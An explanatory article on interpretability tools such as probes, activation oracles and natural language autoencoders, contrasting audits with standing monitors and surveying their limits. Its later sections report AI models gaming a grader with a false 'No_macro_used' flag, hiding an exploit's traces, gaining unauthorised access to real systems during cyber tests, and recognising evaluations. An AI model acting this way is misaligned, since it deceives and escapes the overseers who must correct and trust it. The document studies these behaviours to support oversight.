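# Interpretability tools for auditing deployed AI models, and their limits as routine monitors

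## What activations are, and how an audit differs from a monitor

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. With large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, much of the work is reading the numbers a model computes between taking in a text and producing the next word. Developers do this for two different purposes. In an audit, they investigate a particular model, before or after its release, to find out whether it has some dangerous or unwanted trait. A standing monitor is an automatic check that runs on all or most of a model's everyday traffic and raises alarms even when no one already suspects a problem. The same tools can serve either purpose, but a tool that works well in an audit may be useless as a monitor, and vice versa.

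### From a sentence to an activation

Suppose a user types, "My grandson wants me to try video calls. Which tablet is easiest?" The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare one such as "photoperiodism" may break into several. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, an older open-weight chat model from Meta, each list has 5,120 numbers. The lists then pass through the model's layers in order.

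A layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the list at "tablet" can take in something about "grandson". A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each token's list separately, transforming what is there and often bringing in facts that the model learned in training. Neither part overwrites the list. Each computes an update and adds it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, write the two steps for layer l like this, leaving out some rescaling:

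h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

At any point in the model, h equals the token's original list of numbers plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the vector h at one layer, for one token. A model with 40 layers that reads a thousand tokens computes 40,000 activations, each with thousands of numbers.

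After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. It uses those scores to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

### What an activation can hold that the output does not

At each step, the model reduces thousands of numbers to a single token, and much of the information behind that choice never appears in words. The user with the grandson has not given an age, and a reply that recommends a tablet with large icons need not mention age either. The model may still have represented "older adult" somewhere in its middle layers and based its advice on that.

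Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for guesses of this kind in LLaMa2Chat-13B. They had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user played a person of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, then trained simple classifiers to read those traits from the activations. On conversations not used for training, the best classifiers were right 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the trait. The researchers also shifted the activations towards a chosen trait while the model was answering. When asked about getting to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights before the shift, but said that no direct flights existed after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low. Someone reading that conversation would see the false claim about flights but not the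 assumption about the user's status behind it.

That second experiment matters more than the accuracy figures. Barez and colleagues point out that a classifier can pick up information that a model computed and never used again, so a successful reading shows only that the information is present. If changing the trait changes the answer, that is evidence that the model relies on it. However, role-played users may reveal their traits more readily than real people do. GPT-4, given only the text of the conversations, identified the assigned age, gender or status in 88% to 95% of cases, so the traits were usually evident without the activations. The activations add evidence that this particular model had inferred them.

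In other experiments, the text reveals much less to an outside reader. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) studied models that other researchers had trained to withhold information. Some of these models hinted at a secret word but never stated it, and others tailored their answers to a user of one gender while denying that they knew the user's gender. The test prompts did not contain the secret. The models had learned it in training, and it could appear in their activations even when they declined to reveal it.

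### The main tools

A linear probe scores an activation for one property, such as "this user is over 64" or "this request is part of a cyberattack", by computing a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. Training the probe requires labeled examples, so somebody has to collect texts that have the property and texts that lack it.

The logit lens needs no labels or training. It takes an activation from a middle layer, applies the matrix the model normally uses only at the end, and shows which tokens the model would favour if it stopped computing there. The result is often suggestive but can mislead, because a middle layer may not store information in the format that matrix works on.

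A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as the sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, where each feature ideally stands for one concept. It learns the dictionary by training on many unlabelled activations until it can rebuild each one from a few features. The features have no labels either, so a person or another model has to work out what each one means from the texts that trigger it most strongly.

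An attribution graph is built from a whole prompt and shows which features influenced which others in producing one output token, with an estimated strength for each link. It needs no labels, but it relies on a simplified stand-in for parts of the model, so it may capture only some of what the model computed.

An activation explainer is a language model trained to describe in words the activations of another model, the target model. There are two main kinds. An activation oracle takes activations and a question, such as "Is the assistant hiding something?", and produces an answer. It learns largely from labelled examples, for which researchers already know the correct answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the other kind, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which takes only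 an activation and produces a short description. An NLA can be trained without labels for what activations mean, because its training rewards descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation.

To label examples, researchers must already know what they are looking for. This suits a monitor with a fixed target but is awkward for an investigator who knows only that a model did something strange.

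All these tools require access to the model's internals, which few people outside the company that built it have. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sorts investigators by their level of access. The typical investigator with full, "white-box" access is the model's owner, while a regulator who arrives after an incident typically sees only inputs, outputs and outward behaviour. Most audits that read activations are therefore done by developers on their own models. How much outsiders lose depends on the task. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) varied all three resources across three sample audits and concluded that for some tasks, access to outputs may work as well as access to internals if the auditor has adequate data and computing power. For detecting deception, access to internals did not seem to help on unfamiliar kinds of data, plausibly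 because the probes were specialised to the deception in their training data.

### Two different jobs

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report that draws on interviews with 25 experts, divides the oversight of AI systems into auditing before release, monitoring during use and investigating incidents afterwards. Investigating an incident is much like auditing before release. Both come to an end, and in both, people (or AI agents working for them) check each lead before anyone acts on it, so it makes sense to call both audits. A standing monitor has no end date, and most of the time nobody is looking at its output.

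Auditors choose their cases, while a monitor has to take whatever users send. An auditor picks transcripts (full records of what a model read and wrote in a session) that look odd, or builds test scenarios that should provoke the behaviour they are worried about. That behaviour is therefore usually far more common in an auditor's cases than in a monitor's.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a rough idea of the gap. Anthropic used an NLA to look for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's representation that it is being tested. The NLA's descriptions showed signs of it in 16% of runs on a test of destructive behaviour while coding, 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, and less than 1% of real conversations from users who had let Anthropic train on their data. These figures can't be checked against what the model actually believes, and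 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using them only to compare one setting with another. The low rate in real conversations is a problem for a monitor, because when true cases are rare, even a small error rate can make most alarms false.

Audits and monitors also differ in how much time they have. An audit can take as long as the release schedule allows. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that has much less time. Its probe reads the activations that Google's Gemini computes while processing a user's prompt, and scores the prompt for signs of a cyberattack. If the score passes a threshold, the system can intervene instead of continuing the reply. A score that arrived the next morning might still help to ban an account, but it would be too late to stop the reply.

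An auditor who reads something alarming in an NLA's description can change the prompt and run the model again, search the training data, or try a different tool. A monitor has less time, so often only another automatic system can check its alarms. Many developers use a cascade, in which a check that needs little computation screens everything and passes the doubtful cases to one that needs more. In one set-up that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe decided the clear cases alone and sent the rest, about 8%, to a full language model.

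Monitors of this kind can read a model's text instead of its activations. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes automated systems that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before or between its actions, and flag anything that looks suspicious. The developer can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or review it in more depth.

Finally, an audit can use more computation per case than a routine monitor can. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so describing a 10,000-token transcript at a single layer would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the practical limit at roughly that transcript length. Auditors can work within this limit by choosing which activations to read. In the study of evaluation awareness, for instance, the researchers read 50 randomly chosen tokens from each transcript.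 A monitor that has to cover everything cannot be so selective. A probe is more practical for this because it adds very little computation to what the model already does to produce the activations. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model as the classifier.

### Why a tool can pass one test and fail the other

Because of these differences, audits and monitors have different standards of success. Barez and colleagues advise choosing methods for monitoring a model in use mainly for their scalability and robustness, and methods for auditing mainly for their recall, which is the share of real problems a method finds.

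An explainer could be an excellent tool for an audit even if only two of its ten suggestions about why a model misbehaved were right, as long as checking all ten is easier than finding the cause without them. If the same explainer ran on a million conversations a day, it would produce more false leads than its operators could check, even if somebody could pay for the computation.

Probes have the opposite weakness, which is that they are narrow. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) presents a monitor that enforces one fixed policy on cyberattacks for one target model, trained on labels from a language model acting as judge. Its developers leave a probe that could take a new policy without retraining to future work. This narrowness does little harm if the operator knows exactly what to catch, but an investigator trying to explain unforeseen behaviour would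 learn little from such a probe. Current practice roughly follows this division. According to Taylor and colleagues, probes are starting to enter production, while more advanced tools remain experimental aids to auditing.

People who work on these tools disagree about how much developers should rely on them, and for what. Some think activation explainers belong in audits, where they supply hypotheses for other methods to test, which is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using NLAs. Others think developers should run internal monitors on all traffic, since a probe that takes little compute can catch misuse as it happens. A third group thinks developers should rely first on what models write and do, and above all on the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring the chain of thought as potentially far more effective than monitoring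 actions and outputs alone.

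## How activations are turned into readable text

A language model first looks up a list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding. The model's layers will process any list of the right length, so researchers can insert an activation where a token's embedding would normally go, write ordinary instructions around it, and let the model continue the text. Activation explainers use a version of this technique to insert an activation from the target model into a second language model, usually a copy of the target, which then describes the activation in words.

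Without further training, a copy of the model reads activations badly, because activations from a middle layer are quite unlike the embeddings it learned to read. In 2024 Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt fine-tuned a copy to answer questions about activations from conversations, using questions whose answers they already knew. They called this task LatentQA. In December 2025 Karvonen and colleagues built on it with activation oracles, which they trained on much more varied data.

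### Activation oracles: questions with known answers

Suppose a target model has read a film review and a researcher has saved three activations from its layer 18. The prompt for the oracle would be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each question mark holds a place for one activation. In one of the oracle's first layers, Karvonen and colleagues add the saved activations at those places:

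h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

Here hᵢ is the vector the oracle computed at placeholder i, vᵢ is the activation from the target model, and the double bars stand for a vector's length. Dividing vᵢ by its length leaves only its direction. Multiplying by the length of hᵢ then makes it as long as hᵢ, so activations from different layers have a similar size when they are added. The original LatentQA method replaced the oracle's vector instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacing it at the same layer, the vectors grew 100,000-fold during training.

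The oracle is trained on about a million examples. About 64,000 come from the LatentQA data, in which the assistant is given a system prompt (an instruction the user doesn't normally see) to behave in a certain way, for example like a pirate. The oracle receives activations from the conversation and answers questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Another 336,000 examples are yes-or-no questions made from existing classification datasets, such as whether the sentence "The city of Paris is in Italy" is true.

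The other 600,000 examples train the oracle in context prediction. It gets activations from a stretch of text and has to write the tokens that came just before or after that stretch. The answers come from the text itself, so researchers can make as many examples as they like without human labels. The task also seems to teach something general. In a test on the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, Karvonen and colleagues kept the total at 400,000 examples and used 60% of them for context prediction. The oracle improved on most measures, although it was trained on fewer questions and answers. Training on the full million improved it further.

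However, context prediction may teach oracles a shortcut. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the released Qwen3 oracles and attributed many of their apparent successes to "text inversion". An oracle trained to recover nearby words can infer roughly what text the target model was processing and answer from that, as anyone with the transcript could. Such an answer may be correct without revealing anything about the target model's internal state.

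### How oracles did on four auditing tasks

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether oracles could recover information that was not in the text by using auditing games, in which auditors must find a hidden property that somebody deliberately trained into a model. They trained each oracle only on activations from the original model, then applied it without further training to later versions that had a hidden property.

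| What the target model hides | Oracle against the best earlier tool that reads internals | Oracle against the best method that uses only text |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word that it hints at but never states | 21% against 4% correct | Better |
| The user's gender, which it denies knowing | Better | Better |
| An encoded instruction that it follows without revealing | 59% against 52% correct | Worse |
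| Fine-tuning on bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports | Tied, at 2 points out of 5 | Slightly better |

The earlier tools were the logit lens, for the secret word and the encoded instruction, and sparse autoencoders, for the user's gender. The best text-only method on these three tasks was to write the opening of a user's message, such as "The secret is", and let the target model finish it. This method worked better than the oracle on the encoded instruction because it could get the target to reveal its secret.

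For the bad-advice models, the researchers subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same harmless prompt, a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The oracle described the difference, and an agent built on GPT-5 used the descriptions to guess what the fine-tuning had been about. The agent scored two points for identifying the right field, such as finance, and more for noticing that the model was misaligned. It probably couldn't have noticed the misalignment, since most of these models behaved normally outside their narrow subject.

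These results are encouraging mainly because the oracle needed so little adjustment. The earlier methods used up to four steps, tuned by hand for each task, while the oracle got one plain question, such as "What is the secret word in this text?" The researchers wrote two wordings of the question and kept whichever did better on separate validation prompts. But 21% is still low, since an auditor who trusted the oracle's first answer about the secret word would be wrong about four times in five.

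Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether explainers convey anything about a target model beyond the input it received. They fine-tuned models on biographies of invented people, then gave them a prompt containing only a person's name. Recovering that prompt (text inversion) would not reveal facts such as the person's favourite food. LatentQA explainers did little better than chance at reporting these facts.

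Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the test and shuffled the facts so that a name gave no hint of nationality or tastes. On open-weight models, the oracles' accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training data, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The open-weight models themselves answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly. So the oracles recovered some information that was absent from the text, but only a small part of the information stored in the models.

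Better training data improves activation oracles. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that many LatentQA questions concern details of a prompt that the activations may not retain, so an oracle trained on them learns to guess. To replace them, the researchers had Claude split a target model's chain of thought in two and write questions about the second part that the text of the first part would not answer but its activations plausibly might. On the researchers' own benchmark, where chance performance scores zero, this change alone raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Using activations from several layers, along with other changes, raised it to 0.435.

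The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) receives activations from every layer of the target model, each inserted at the oracle's matching layer. Three eighths of its training examples are about how the target represents the user, and a quarter train it to predict the target's replies or the next step of its reasoning.

### Natural language autoencoders: a round trip through words

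Training an oracle requires known answers, which nobody has for thoughts that a model never expresses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each description on how well another model could rebuild the activation from it. Their method is a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input into a code and then restore the input from that code, and in an NLA the code is English text.

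The round trip goes as follows:

1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers save an activation h from one layer. For the Claude models, they usually chose a layer about two thirds of the way through.
2. The verbalizer, a full-sized copy of the target, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. In place of one token's embedding, the researchers insert h, multiplied by a constant.
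3. The verbalizer writes a description z, made up of four or five short snippets. It picks each token partly at random, so the same activation can produce different descriptions.
4. The reconstructor, a copy of the target cut off after the layer that h came from, reads z inside another fixed prompt. A learned linear transformation turns its activation at the last token into a rebuilt vector, AR(z).

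The reconstructor never sees h or the original text, so anything it knows about this activation must come through z. Training tries to make the rebuilt vector match the original, which means minimising the loss

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

The expression inside the bars subtracts one vector from the other, number by number. Squaring the length of the result gives the error for one activation, and E averages this error over many activations and descriptions.

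A raw error is hard to interpret, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare it with the error of a system that ignores its input and always returns the average activation, h̄. The result is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Suppose a toy model has two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.2) for the first and (0.4, 0.6) for the second, the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.32, which average 0.2. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is then 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. Perfect reconstruction would score 1, and always returning the average would score 0. FVE measures how close the reconstructed activations are to the originals, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of the statements in the descriptions are true.

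### Training the two halves

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first initialized both halves as plain copies of the target model, but training was unstable. The verbalizer produced nonsense because it had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. In some early runs, the FVE rose even as the text became garbled, because the reconstructor had learned to decode text that no human could read.

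They therefore added a warm start. They cut passages off at random points, saved the target model's activation at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would be "thinking about" as it predicted what came next. One passage, about a Korean royal court, broke off in the middle of the word "Joseon". Claude listed the formal historical style, the account of a cabinet meeting, and the unfinished name that the next token had to complete. They then trained the verbalizer to produce such summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from summaries. This usually brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

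Claude wrote these summaries from the text, without seeing any activations, so they are educated guesses about what a model might represent. They give the verbalizer its style and a starting point for what its descriptions should contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that using them introduces unknown biases.

After the warm start, the verbalizer and reconstructor train together while the target model stays unchanged. In each step, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation in a batch. A regression update then adjusts the reconstructor's weights slightly to bring its output, AR(z), closer to the original activation, h.

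The verbalizer has to be trained differently, by reinforcement learning, because its weights affect the error only through the words it picks, and gradients can't pass back through that choice. Each description gets a reward that rises as the reconstruction error falls, and descriptions that score higher than others for the same activation become more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues subtract a penalty from this reward to keep the verbalizer's language readable. The penalty grows as the verbalizer's next-token probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Without a restraint like this, the two halves of the system could develop a code that people can't read.

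The FVE rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each further gain took many more steps than the last. It ended between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models the researchers studied, Opus 4.6 and two versions of the smaller Haiku.

The researchers tested whether the descriptions contained a private code by paraphrasing finished ones, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. If the reconstructor had relied on hidden signals in the exact wording, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) should have fallen sharply. It fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to lie in the meaning of the words. The writing did get worse during training, though, because training didn't reward good prose.

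### What the loss does not reward

The loss does not measure whether a description is true. It rewards a sentence only for helping the reconstructor rebuild the activation, so a false sentence can earn full reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) distinguishes identifying an activation from describing it. A sentence can contain enough information to pick out one activation from all others and still be wrong about what that activation does.

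*Cycle consistent activation oracles*, by Slava Chalnev, describes a similar method developed independently. Its descriptions of activations from Qwen3-8B were specific enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 about 96% of the time. But when the model read a sum with a two-digit answer, the description never gave that answer. A linear probe on the middle layer could read off the first digit every time, so the layer held at least part of the answer. For a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. Such a description can still allow a good reconstruction because it preserves the outline of the situation.

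*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested the point more directly by corrupting the warm start. The researchers trained one NLA on Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way. For another, they told Claude to make every statement false in the summaries it wrote for the warm start. After the full training, the corrupted NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal one. Claude then checked the claims in the descriptions against the text and rated 0.7% of them as true for the corrupted NLA and 7.6% for the normal one.

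Text that is almost entirely false can still rebuild an activation well, perhaps partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last token correctly, and the last token matters a great deal. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of Claude's normal summaries reached 0.67. False claims may also vary with the original text in a regular way that the reconstructor learns to decode.

The same paper reports that training does remove some kinds of useless text. When the researchers added a sentence to every summary saying that Carthage must be destroyed, reinforcement learning eliminated it within 100 steps. Because the sentence was the same for every activation, it took up space without helping to distinguish between them. A false claim that varies with the text can survive because it may still carry information.

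These experiments used small models, and the problems may be less severe on large ones. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 makes true claims far more often than the one for Qwen2.5-7B, although its FVE is lower, at 0.61. That is another reason not to use FVE to compare the truthfulness of two NLAs.

Within a single training run, however, descriptions did get better as FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set five tests in which they knew what the activation should contain, and the descriptions from all three Claude NLAs improved during training. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on one classification test. Optimising for reconstruction can therefore make descriptions more informative, but researchers have observed this in particular NLAs, and the loss doesn't guarantee it. The section on how far an explanation can be trusted covers how often descriptions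 are wrong and how to tell.

### The rabbit and the mouse

If the loss can't show that a description is right, another possible test is to edit the description, turn the edited version back into an activation, and see whether the target model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyming couplet. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

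Earlier research found that Claude Haiku 3.5 was already considering "rabbit" as a rhyme when it reached the end of the first line. Opus 4.6 seems to do the same, since the NLA's description of its activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely end of the rhyme.

The researchers then rewrote the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and left the rest alone. The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers subtracted one from the other:

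Δ = AR(z_edited) − AR(z_original)

The subtraction removes what the two versions have in common and leaves a direction that points, roughly, from rabbit to mouse. They added this direction to the target model's real activation at the line break and nowhere else:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the push. Once the push was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, appearing about equally often, and one version of the line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

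The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines it produced were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter most at a different layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be partly lost in the reconstruction. The first explanation has some support. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6 but reliably produced "mouse" on Haiku 3.5, where the NLA read the layer where earlier researchers had found the plan.

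This is good evidence that the activation at the line break influences the rhyme and that the rabbit in the description corresponds to something the model uses. It provides little evidence about the other claims in the same description, which also quoted the heading "Foolish poetry!" and a line about a white jacket, neither of which was in the prompt.

Another possible explanation is that the push simply made the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned, because the edit had put that word into the description. A further experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. They then edited the NLA's descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and pushed the activation in the corresponding direction. The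 model gave odd answers more often, and the increase was larger than when they pushed the activation in a random direction. The edit changed only the description of the reward, so the model was responding to more than a favoured word.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the NLA had captured what the model believed about its reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice but think "belief" is too strong a word. The same intervention would have the same effect on a record of the task's instructions or a leaning towards a certain kind of output. The effect was also fragile, and it didn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

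### Free description or a chosen question

In an investigation, the main practical difference between the two kinds of explainer is that the auditor can choose the subject with an oracle but not with an NLA. For example, the auditor can ask an oracle directly whether the target model thinks it is being tested. An NLA's description covers whatever its training has led it to include, and may never mention the property the auditor cares about.

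An auditor's question can give an oracle a cue to guess from. Suppose a model starts answering an English-speaking user in Russian, and an auditor asks an oracle whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker. The oracle could sensibly guess "yes" from the question alone, without reading the activation. It is stronger evidence if an NLA mentions Russian without being asked about it, as happened in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that invented answers from oracles were harder to recognise than invented details from NLAs, because an oracle can build a plausible story around the question.

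When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rephrasing a question moved the scores by up to 10% in either direction. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy, meaning flattery or undue agreement with the user, one such oracle was right only half the time, no better than chance. Its internal scores for "Yes" and "No" still separated the cases fairly well, so they contained information that the written answers didn't show.

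*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle replies in a plain sentence with no sign of how certain it is. Karvonen and colleagues say their oracles often answer even when confidence is low.

Researchers can reduce the question's influence on the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a target model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then asked again with the two options reversed. Averaging the scores cancels any preference for whichever option came last. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) has its explainer describe the activation without access to the question that will be asked.

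An explainer can add its own inferences even when it isn't asked a question. Anthropic's summary of the oracle research gives the example of a target model that represents several facts about a user but hasn't combined them. An oracle trained to predict where users come from might combine these clues and report that the target has identified the user as Irish, when it hasn't. An NLA could make the same mistake, since its verbalizer is also a full language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer is at least less prone to this than the target model would be if asked a follow-up question, because the target could use the whole conversation while the verbalizer receives only a single activation.

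## The case for using activation explainers in audits

An audit often starts with a transcript that nobody can explain. For example, a model may have replied in the wrong language or given an answer that contradicts its own calculator's output. Investigators have many ways to test an explanation, but at this stage they may not have one to test. Supporters of activation explainers say the tools are mainly useful at this stage, for suggesting what the model may have been representing when it acted. Investigators then check the suggestion by other means.

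Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make this case for natural language autoencoders (NLAs). They recommend that an auditor run the NLA on part of a transcript and read the descriptions for themes, giving little weight to details because many are false. A claim deserves more trust if it recurs at several tokens, and the auditor can check any claim about the text against the text. The auditor then forms a hypothesis about why the model acted as it did and tests it with a method that doesn't depend on the NLA, such as changing the prompt or searching the training data.

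Auditors may also need such tools more as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning in its chain of thought. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its chain of thought than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor who has only the transcripts of such models may miss more of what led to an action.

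### Three puzzling transcripts

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the model replied entirely in Russian to an English message in which a user described sitting up in despair at three in the morning, drinking vodka while their mother slept in the next room.

The model still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka", the apparent trigger, to "champagne". The NLA's descriptions had also mentioned Russian at tokens before "vodka". The researchers then searched for the names of languages in the descriptions of five transcripts, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions mentioned the language of the coming reply well before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA wasn't just mentioning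 foreign languages at random.

The model seemed to settle on the user's "real" native language very early and on very little evidence. The researchers suspected that it had learned to do this from faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data. To show that these examples caused the behaviour, they would have to retrain the model without them and see whether it stopped switching languages.

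The second case came from a test of how Opus 4.6 handled tools. A user gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, even though its system prompt told it to report results accurately. The prompt also said that users could not see the tool's output, so the model could have been deliberately hiding the conflict.

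The NLA's descriptions suggested a more ordinary explanation, that the model had computed 491 before it called the tool and then used that stored answer in its reply. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, not at the tokens before it. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch as it wrote and had not planned to deceive anyone.

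The researchers checked the explanation with an attribution graph. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still reading the problem. Both this early result and the tool's 492 influenced the model's answer, the early result more strongly. The graph supports the NLA's account of where 491 came from, but it provides much less evidence about whether the model meant to deceive. For that, the researchers relied on when references to deception appeared in the NLA's descriptions.

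The third case involves Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. During training, a task instructed it not to use macros (shortcuts that expand into longer pieces of code). It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of the script. The NLA's descriptions contained reasoning about a grader and presented the variable as a trick to mislead it, though nothing the model wrote mentioned a grader.

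The independent evidence is weaker here. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied awareness of a grader more closely in a different model and on a toy task, the experiment in which Opus 4.6 gave even numbers because its system prompt rewarded them. Editing the NLA's description of the reward changed the model's answers, which suggests that an NLA can pick up what a model represents about its reward. That experiment can't confirm what Mythos Preview was representing when it wrote the script. However, the false label makes it plausible that Mythos Preview was trying to mislead somebody, and an auditor could have suspected this from the script alone.

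### From audits to incident investigations

Anthropic has continued to use NLAs on newer models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) mentions two examples from the system cards that the company publishes with its models. During Claude Opus 4.8's training, researchers used NLAs to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader, although the prompt had not mentioned grading and the model's output did not acknowledge it. In another investigation, an early version of Mythos Preview devised an exploit to gain extra privileges on a computer, then removed the evidence. The NLA described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection, and parts of the exploit as deliberately made to look harmless.

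An explainer can help even when the facts are already clear. In the second example, the transcript established that the model had removed the evidence, but programs and programmers delete temporary files all the time. The NLA gave reason to think this was concealment rather than routine tidying.

Questions about motive become more pressing after a real incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately enabled internet access and asked Claude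 Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

If a model attacks a real system because it believes the system is simulated, better isolation and more accurate instructions may fix the problem. Developers have a more serious problem with the model itself if it recognises that the system is real and attacks anyway. Lindsey says investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation drove the decision, and considers these natural questions for interpretability.

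However, Anthropic used tools that read text to find the incidents. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts and identified three of the four incidents. After the fourth turned up among transcripts that this search had missed, the company widened the search to about 481 million. An automatic scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. No one could run an NLA on nearly that many transcripts, but auditors could use one to examine a few incidents closely.

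### Does the model think it is in a test?

Developers test a model to predict how it will behave in real use. If the model recognises the tests and behaves better because of it, the results will make it look better behaved than it is. Developers usually learn of this evaluation awareness only when the model writes that it suspects a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for suspicions that Opus 4.6 did not write down.

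One scenario tests whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is going to replace it and is having an affair. In the transcript the researchers examined, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail, and its reasoning contained no mention of a test. But an NLA description of one of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

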